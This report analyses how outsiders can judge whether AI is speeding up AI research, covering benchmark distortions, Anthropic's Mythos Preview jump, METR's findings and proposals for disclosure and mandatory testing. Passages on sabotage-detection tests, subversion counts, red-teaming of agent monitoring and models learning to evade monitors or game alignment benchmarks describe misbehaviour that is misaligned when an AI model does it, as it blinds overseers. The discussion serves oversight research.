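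The theory had a small test in late 2026, when Anthropic published its pretraining loss 12 days after OpenAI did. Kaplan describes this as responding in kind, and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Other frontier developers presumably track loss too, so they probably have figures they haven't published, but they may be withholding them to avoid helping their rivals.

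### Which way each distortion pushes

The table sorts the main distortions by their effect on a reader who takes the public evidence at face value.

| Distortion | Effect on the public's estimate of acceleration | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag | Usually too low | The newest models are missing from public data, though a shortening lag has the opposite effect |
| Saturated tests | Usually too low | Scores near the maximum can hardly rise |
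| Delay between AI help and its results | Too low | Today's models reflect the help that weaker models gave months ago |
| Productivity figures | Usually too high | Staff overrate their gains, and extra code may be worth little |
| Tests with automatic grading | Too high for research as a whole | AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer |
| Reliance on one company | Either | Its rivals may be slower or faster |
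| Selective publication | Either | It depends on whom the company wants to impress |

People can easily overlook the delay before AI help shows up in results. dprkay guesses that better pretraining algorithms take three to six months longer to appear in finished models than improvements to later training do. If so, even someone with access to every internal model would underestimate how much the newest one is helping. dprkay also suggests that capability indices may be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. This could make accelerating progress look steady.

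Automatic grading, by contrast, can make AI agents look more capable than they are. METR gave an AI agent some of the real software tasks from its early-2025 trial. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Anyone who saw only the test results would have greatly overestimated how much of the developers' work it could do. Today's agents are much better, but the gap between passing tests and doing acceptable work may not have closed.

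A single document can mislead readers in both directions. A post on the page of LessWrong forum user wunan noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly saturated all of Anthropic's tests of AI research, while heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The tests could no longer rule out that AI was greatly speeding up research, and the survey probably exaggerated the speedup.

Even for a single figure, the direction of the bias can be uncertain. The poll in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview was opt-in, which probably attracted enthusiasts. But according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the model, the poll also gave 1.25 as an example of an uplift, which may have lowered the answers.

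These distortions affect different quantities, so they don't simply cancel out. A reader could easily underestimate how capable the internal models are while overestimating how much those models speed up research.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on evidence the public doesn't have. Anthropic's capability index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the model's system card. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two lines to the scores, much as Epoch AI did, but chooses an earlier model as the breakpoint. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

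The answer depends heavily on the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's results for two choices.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both of the later slopes imply a rise of roughly 11 points by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Most of the difference comes from spreading that rise over about four and a half months in one calculation and two months in the other. With so few models after the breakpoint, the date of an announcement can change the result a great deal. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio of 4.28 would have been about 2.9.

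The two ratios lead to very different forecasts. The blog post assumes that time horizons had been doubling every three months and that their growth would speed up by the same factor as the index. In six months, horizons would grow fourfold at the old pace, 13-fold at 1.86 times that pace, and nearly 380-fold at 4.28 times. The author thought the jump was probably an outlier and did not expect the fastest growth.

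Outsiders could not agree on whether Mythos Preview was a jump. Todd reported that external estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's public index, but that it showed about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. A reader replied that both results came from the same data. Someone had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare the model with OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so the model could be a big jump for Anthropic and still be normal progress for the industry.

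#### Why the cause matters

Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals
- an unusually large training run
- general skills that help agents with long tasks of every kind
- AI making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

If the jump came from luck or a single large training run, progress in later models should fall back towards the old trend, as the steady-progress scenario would suggest. If AI caused it, the new, much better model should cause an even bigger jump, which is how a surge would begin. The index score is the same in both cases, so outsiders needed evidence about what had happened inside Anthropic to tell them apart.

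Anthropic said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". In interviews, the people involved told the company that they had made the advances without much help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. It gave more detail to external reviewers.

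This statement deserves some skepticism. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration caused by AI, so the company had a reason to credit people rather than AI, whether or not they deserved it. It had also recently asked for similar trust in its February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

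But the claim is probably true. The external reviewers could have contradicted it, and Todd had reached a similar conclusion from public information. He thought AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive at the time, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That is far too little to explain six months of progress in two months.

The actual cause of the jump is less clear. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is much larger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research speculated that Anthropic had used about 10^27 operations to train it. But according to the blog post, that is roughly the amount expected from the long-run growth in training compute, so a large training run explains the jump only if Anthropic had previously been below that trend.

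#### What later models showed

Even if people caused the jump, Mythos Preview could still have sped up the work that followed. In an Anthropic survey of 18 researchers, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents.

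Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This was weak evidence against a surge, because staff had had too little time with Mythos Preview for it to contribute much to Opus 4.7.

By November, METR's chart showed Anthropic's scores rising by about 29 points a year, which almost exactly matched the lower of the two April estimates. The 4.28-fold figure therefore predicted later progress poorly, but progress did not return to the old trend either.

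dprkay replotted the chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. This would reconcile Anthropic's claim in April with METR's estimate in November that AI causes most of the current acceleration. People could have made the initial breakthrough, after which AI helped to keep progress faster than before.

The public still can't check this account. dprkay notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report prefers a rival explanation, which appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

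### Whether public trends are enough

Some commentators think outsiders already have most of the evidence they need. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues, mainly from public information such as research papers, that AI research is heading towards full automation. It predicts that within a year or two a model will train its own successor from start to finish, at least as a demonstration with models below the frontier. But Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, co-founded Anthropic, and what he knows privately may have helped him judge which public evidence to trust.

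Mowshowitz argues that METR's finding should have surprised nobody. People at the companies had been warning that progress was speeding up, and Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of about 1.7 on its own index in the system card for its Haiku model. He changed his views only slightly, and thinks that anyone who made major changes had previously made a mistake.

Public data can also settle some questions. In early 2025, there were reasonable arguments that AI agents would be able to do eight-hour tasks by that summer. By August, ryan_greenblatt could see from public models that this had not happened and that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Internal models would have had to be far ahead of the public ones to change that conclusion.

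The best test of this view is to compare outsiders' estimates with METR's findings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculate from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Before METR's report, they had expected a much smaller speedup.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Pace relative to before | Part due to AI |
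|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, spring 2026 | Public | Too early to tell | About 1.2 |
| Anthropic's Haiku system card | Index scores that Anthropic chose to publish | About 1.7 | Not separated |
| dprkay, November 2026 | METR's published chart | 1.63, after a jump | Not separated |
| METR, November 2026 | Internal records and interviews | About 2 | About 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues calculate |

Careful outsiders came close to METR's estimate of the pace of progress, although they depended on scores that Anthropic had chosen to publish. They were much less successful at identifying the cause. Some of that difference reflects a real change, because AI was helping more by October than in spring. But even in November, nostalgebraist could look at much the same trend and reasonably suspect that Anthropic was just benefiting late from reinforcement learning.

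So public trends provide most of the information needed to predict how good next year's models will be, but they are much less useful for telling whether a surge has started, because that depends on what is causing the trends.

### How forecasters revised their views

METR's report changed many forecasts within a week. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the team, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, everyone on the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change.

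The report had this effect because the team's model had not predicted anything like it. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be sped up at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. When something so unlikely happens, forecasters should put much more weight on models that gave it a higher probability.

The forecasters updated their forecast in several ways. They extrapolated simple trends, such as staff's reports of their own uplift or the share of tasks that AI does at Anthropic, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their old model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of these runs reached the Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well gave later dates, because it ruled out many of the runs in which AI's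 contribution was growing fastest.

The February date deserves less weight than the others because it assumes the 1.7 figure is correct. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, and its estimate of AI's share is subjective. When a measurement is one to which a model gives a very low probability, forecasters should doubt both the model and the measurement. The authors call their analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary.

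Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, more important than the Hugging Face attack. Like Redwood Research, she calculated how much faster researchers must work for AI to double the overall pace of progress. She estimated that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power contribute equally to that improvement, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

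Cotra then raised this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She noted that the new figure was close to the twelvefold uplift Anthropic's staff reported. The match is less impressive than it looks, because people tend to overestimate their own uplift and her calculation could easily have given 5 or 15.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He now expects full automation much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that this acceleration will follow.

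Davidson's reason is that the feedback loop has three steps. Better models have to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort even if computing power doesn't grow any faster, and the extra effort has to produce better models. METR's findings are strong evidence that the first step works. They also count against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but a shortage could still start to matter later.

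He adds that someone who doubts AI caused the speed-up should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought, since something must explain the speed-up. This doesn't quite follow, because faster hiring would also explain it without making either step stronger, and part of the measured speed-up could be an error in the index.

These different reactions could all be reasonable. Mowshowitz had expected a result like METR's and barely changed his view, while Lifland and colleagues had considered it very unlikely and changed theirs a lot.

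A new figure in December also got mixed reactions. Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic's post on pretraining loss mentions an internal model that scores 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. One reply said the new score was on trend. Another said the gap between the two models was not surprising, but called the 4.5-point rise in Anthropic's best internal score since September an extremely dramatic leap.

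Both descriptions fit. A rise of 4.5 points in about two months is 27 points a year, which is close to the recent pace of 29 but about 1.7 times the old one. This suggests that fast progress is continuing, but it is not clear evidence of a surge, which would require the pace to keep rising. The gap of 6.9 points between the internal model and Fable 5.2 is about three months of progress at the recent pace. That estimate may be off by a month or so, because Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives that model a score of only 177.12, so the company may have calculated the two sets of scores differently.

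## Proposals to disclose more, and the case against them

METR could write its November 2026 report on Anthropic only because the company had agreed to an assessment. Researchers and some AI companies have proposed ways to make such information available more regularly.

### Regular reports on internal models

According to its *Updates*, METR published its views in June 2025 on what companies should share so that outsiders could see the risks from frontier models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* turned these views into a plan to request information from each company, combine it with METR's own tests, and regularly publish an assessment of whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI.

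*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions for companies to answer. They cover any model a company uses for sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use the model.

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose |
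|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring; results of misalignment tests |
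| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond |

A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or evaluators such as METR would get the details. The paper proposes a separate report rather than a section in a system card, because a system card can leave out research that did not contribute to the released model.

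Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions for companies unwilling to answer everything: how internal models differ from public ones, what safety mitigations are in place, which behaviours the company watches for, and how much of the training process people review. The answer to the last would directly measure delegation, and hardly any company publishes such a measure. But none of the four answers would show how much of the research AI does or how fast progress is.

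In guidance from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari and colleagues propose that whenever a company begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a report arguing that this use is safe. The report could focus on the most capable or riskiest model, and the same report would serve regulators in California, New York and the EU. Information about insider threats would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

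This timing would have worked for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic staff used for six weeks before the public heard of it. Charnock and colleagues' condition about significant changes would probably have covered it too, but the company would decide which changes are significant. They mention that this could be made less arbitrary by requiring an update whenever a change undermines the company's published argument that its internal use is safe.

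Reports like these could help attackers avoid the behaviours that trigger an alarm. A misaligned model that has read the report could do the same. Charnock and colleagues reply that the risk comes mainly from descriptions of safeguards, which a company could show only to evaluators and regulators. It could say more in public about how it trains models to behave well.

Safeguards can also improve when outsiders examine them. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But every outside organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

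Companies may also worry about their reputations, since reporting that their agents run for days without supervision would attract criticism. Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't fully remove this risk. But the risk is hardly a reason against disclosure, because one purpose of reporting is to let people object to dangerous practices.

### Metrics of research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, which cover the surge scenario better than the reports above. Some extend measures that companies already publish, such as benchmark scores and staff surveys. The less familiar ones include the following.

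| Metric | How a company would measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight tests | Tell an AI to sabotage research in a controlled setting, and count how often the company's systems catch it | Does not show whether models would try this unprompted |
| High-stakes decisions | Ask staff how AI contributed to decisions such as starting a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Use software to track the hours spent on each activity, including checking AI's work | Misses thinking away from the screen, and invades privacy |
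| Defects | Sample AI-written work and find the share with faults, by severity and type of review | Some faults go unnoticed |
| Subversion incidents | Count real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | AI may hide the attempts |
| Permission lists | List what agents may do with each level of human approval | Practice may differ from policy |

Anthropic has published a figure related to the defects metric. According to *When AI builds itself*, if an automated reviewer had checked every code change, it would have spotted about one in three of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on claude.ai. The figure is useful, but it measures only the automated reviewer's performance, and only on bugs that someone eventually found.

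Disclosing the number of subversion incidents could discourage companies from looking for them. If agents attempted sabotage 100 times at each of two companies, and one company caught 80 attempts while the other caught 20, the company with better monitoring would appear four times as dangerous. If a high count leads to bad publicity or regulation, the easiest way to lower it is to monitor less.

Keeping the count confidential, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for reviews of internal governance, would reduce this incentive. Another solution is to publish the count alongside the results of the oversight tests. If those tests show that one company catches 80% of sabotage and the other 20%, dividing each count by the catch rate gives 100 for both. The tests may overstate the catch rate, since a model that chooses to sabotage research may hide it better than one following a tester's instructions.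 But the correction would at least stop rewarding companies for not looking for sabotage.

Even accurate automation metrics could give late warning of a surge in AI progress. If AI did almost all of the research while people still chose its direction, progress might speed up only a little. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically, but Chan and colleagues point out that the metrics might barely change. It would therefore be a mistake to wait for a sharp rise in the metrics before preparing for a surge.

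### Anthropic's compute measurement

In September 2026, Anthropic published its estimate of AI-led research, its oversight figures and a measurement of how it allocates computing power. IT之家 reports that the computing measurement covers the split between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could measure the same things.

Wheatley quotes Anthropic as saying that it measures computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is true of total computing power. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of the computing power that five leading developers use for research and for running models.

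The split between safety and other research is much harder to verify, because it depends on how the company labels its work. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either. Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety research's share of computing power doesn't show the total effort behind it.

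A single week can also be unrepresentative. If safety research steadily uses 10 units of computing power and other research uses 90, the safety share is 10%. If a large training run adds 100 units that week, the share falls to 5%, even though safety research hasn't changed. A quarterly average, with large training runs reported separately, would be far more informative.

Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor key metrics such as these. That would address much of the problem of trust, but Anthropic withdrew METR's planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety. Allowing the new evaluators to complete such a check would be reassuring.

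### A worked example: the capital share

One of Chan and colleagues' metrics needs only figures that companies already record for budgets and taxes. It is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing:

computing costs of research ÷ total research spending × 100.

The total includes staff and other costs. If AI takes over work from people, a larger share of the money should go to computing and a smaller share to salaries.

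Suppose a company spends $4 billion on research in a quarter: $2.5 billion on training and experiments, $0.5 billion on running agents that do research, and $1 billion on staff and everything else. The first two are spending on computing, so its capital share is 3/4, or 75%. A year later, it spends $6 billion a quarter on computing and still spends $1 billion on the rest, so the share is 6/7, or about 86%.

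How to interpret this rise depends on where the extra $3 billion went. If it all went to agents, AI is probably doing much more of the research, as the surge scenario predicts, though progress may not have sped up. Gradual loss of control would also be more concerning, because spending on agents would have grown sevenfold while spending on the people who could check them stayed the same. A misaligned agent would have more places to hide sabotage, but the rise would not be evidence that any agent was trying to.

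If the money went to a larger training run, or if chip prices doubled, the rise would also fit steady progress. Training was becoming more expensive long before AI could do much research, so a rising capital share on its own is about as likely under steady progress as under a surge. A flat share is only weak evidence against a surge, because AI can make the remaining human work more valuable before replacing it. If higher salaries had doubled the company's other costs to $2 billion, the share would still be 6/8 = 75%.

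Chan and colleagues recommend combining the capital share with a breakdown of computing by use, which would separate running agents from training. Reporting chip-hours as well as dollars would remove the effect of prices. Publishing the ratio of computing costs to other costs would also help, because the capital share changes little once it is high. If computing costs rise from $3 billion to $24 billion while other costs stay at $1 billion, the ratio rises from 3 to 24, but the share rises only from 75% to 96%.

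A company could also mislead people without publishing a false number. The table applies different accounting choices to the first quarter in the example.

| Accounting choice | Capital share |
|---|---|
| Agents valued at what they cost to run, and only cash pay counted | 3/4 = 75% |
| Agents valued at the prices customers pay, assumed to be four times the cost | 4.5/5.5 = 82% |
| Staff's share awards, assumed to be worth another $1 billion, included | 3/5 = 60% |
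| A $1 billion training run counted as product development | 2/3 = 67% |

A company trying to impress investors might choose the 82% figure, and one trying to avoid regulation might choose 60%. Some figures already use customer prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at these prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. If agents account for a fast-growing part of the budget, the choice of price will increasingly affect the capital share.

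Most of these tricks would fail if every company had to use the same published method and an outside accountant checked the result. Without a common method, trends within one company would be more trustworthy than comparisons between companies, as long as that company kept using the same method.

### Who would check the reports

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a company's report, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later expose them. This seems too optimistic. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate how far it has automated research because it fears government intervention, and a written record exposes a false statement only if someone sees the evidence against it.

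METR examines the evidence itself, an approach it described in October 2026. Its assessments can cover unreleased models because they concern the company as a whole. METR designed its assessment of four companies to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a new release. Companies can still redact non-public details, as Anthropic did.

The terms for evaluators have recently improved substantially. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review completely, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have broad internal access and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, which matters because a company that can only redact details can't suppress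 an unwelcome conclusion.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is worth much less if each company decides what its evaluator can see.

Cost is a reasonable but not decisive objection to outside assessments. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. Assessing ten companies four times a year at that depth would take 20 person-years annually, a tiny expense next to the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic alone spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so money may not be the main obstacle. It may be harder to find enough people who understand frontier research and have no ties to the companies.

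Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of the companies' own reports to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process. Later reports could reuse system cards and the confidential summaries that state laws require, and they could be short if little had changed.

#### Mandatory testing

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for going beyond transparency laws. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws made sense while it was unclear what form the risks would take, but that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground if they are unsafe.

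Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers. Companies would also have to report safety incidents in these areas promptly and protect their models from theft. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or deter the model's deployment.

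Amodei himself raises the objection that regulators often know too little to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Badly designed tests could burden companies without catching the important risks. Cotra is concerned more generally that auditors have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught models to do well on them. A law requiring a passing score could make this worse by giving companies more reason to train for the test.

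Officials with the power to block models could also use it against companies they dislike. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rivals may suspect that the rules would favour Anthropic, since it already pays for much of this work and a smaller company could find strict testing harder to afford. A high enough computing threshold would exempt most small companies, but it could also exempt a dangerous model that someone trained with unusually little computing power.

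Timing is a more serious gap for the surge scenario. Amodei's list doesn't specify when testing would happen, and his comparison with aircraft is about blocking or reversing a release. To cover models that do research inside the company, the law would have to require testing before extensive internal use and let the government restrict that use too.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed a way for companies to restrain themselves without waiting for a law. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomes shared measures, but thinks using loss has three drawbacks that a complete system would have to address.

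One weakness is that a limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which barely changed the loss. The proposal would therefore depend heavily on the other measurements, and someone would have to check that companies had reached their milestones.

### Telling fewer people, or telling them later

The strongest objection to public disclosure is still that it could help rivals speed up. Even if companies published only rounded figures, a company that learned its rival had moved a lot of computing power to internal agents might feel it had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest several compromises, each of which gives up something different.

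A company could publish less precise figures. This works well for the progress speed-up, as with the "roughly two" that METR suggested to Anthropic. It does less to prevent a race, since even a rounded number may alarm a rival. But rivals who know nothing may assume the worst and race anyway.

Governments could collect confidential figures and publish only totals or averages for the industry. Chan and colleagues suggest this for AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the use of computing power and the capital share. No company would have to reveal its own position, but an average can hide what matters most, such as a surge at one company. If four companies are progressing at their old pace and one is progressing three times as fast, the average is 1.4 times the old pace. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would reveal the possible surge. The average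 also has to include enough companies, because with only two, each could work out the other's figure.

Delaying disclosure protects information that loses its commercial value quickly, such as the fact that a company has started a large training run. Charnock and colleagues propose telling regulators and auditors first how internal models are related to public ones, and telling the public a little later. But if AI progress doubles in speed, a figure published three months late misses as much progress as used to take six months. Delay is therefore a poor compromise for signs that progress is speeding up, though it may be acceptable for explaining an incident after the company has fixed the cause.

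If companies told only the government, the information would reach officials who can act on it, provided they have the expertise to understand it. The public would have to trust those officials and could not tell whether they had ignored a warning. A trusted evaluator can publish its conclusions, which gives the public more to judge by, but readers still have to rely on the evaluator when the most important evidence is secret.

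These options work best together. Companies could publish rounded figures for the progress speed-up, the share of training changes that people review and the number of serious incidents, while two or more evaluators checked the confidential details. Those three figures would probably not help a rival train a better model.

### What companies have adopted

Anthropic has adopted the most proposals, though usually in its own form, and no law requires it to continue. OpenAI has published its loss record and some figures on its research agents, and Google and Meta joined METR's four-company assessment. The mandatory testing Amodei wants is not law. The June 2026 executive order provides only for voluntary access, and the audits Illinois will require from 2028 will cover compliance with the state's own law.

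| Proposal | Hidden signs it would reveal | Who would see them | Adopted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's company-wide assessments | Best internal model, delegation and incidents; also the progress speed-up where a company shares the data | METR, and the public after redactions | By four companies in early 2026; Anthropic has since given METR more access |
| Charnock and colleagues' 15 questions | Best internal model and delegation | The public in summary; regulators or evaluators in detail | Only in scattered disclosures |
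| Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics | Research done by AI, delegation and incidents; some evidence on the progress speed-up | Companies, with sensitive figures going to governments | In part, mainly benchmarks, misalignment tests and staff surveys |
| Maheshwari and colleagues' internal-use reports | Capabilities and risks of the best internal model | Regulators, with a public summary | State laws require summaries, but the guidance is voluntary |
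| Anthropic's three measurements | Research done by AI and part of delegation | The public; embedded evaluators are to monitor them | By Anthropic, in September 2026 |
| Amodei's mandatory testing | Dangerous capabilities of the models tested, and incidents | Testers and the government | No |
| Pachocki's common limits | Progress in pretraining, plus whatever else companies agree to measure | The public, if companies publish the measurements | OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss; the limits are still a proposal |
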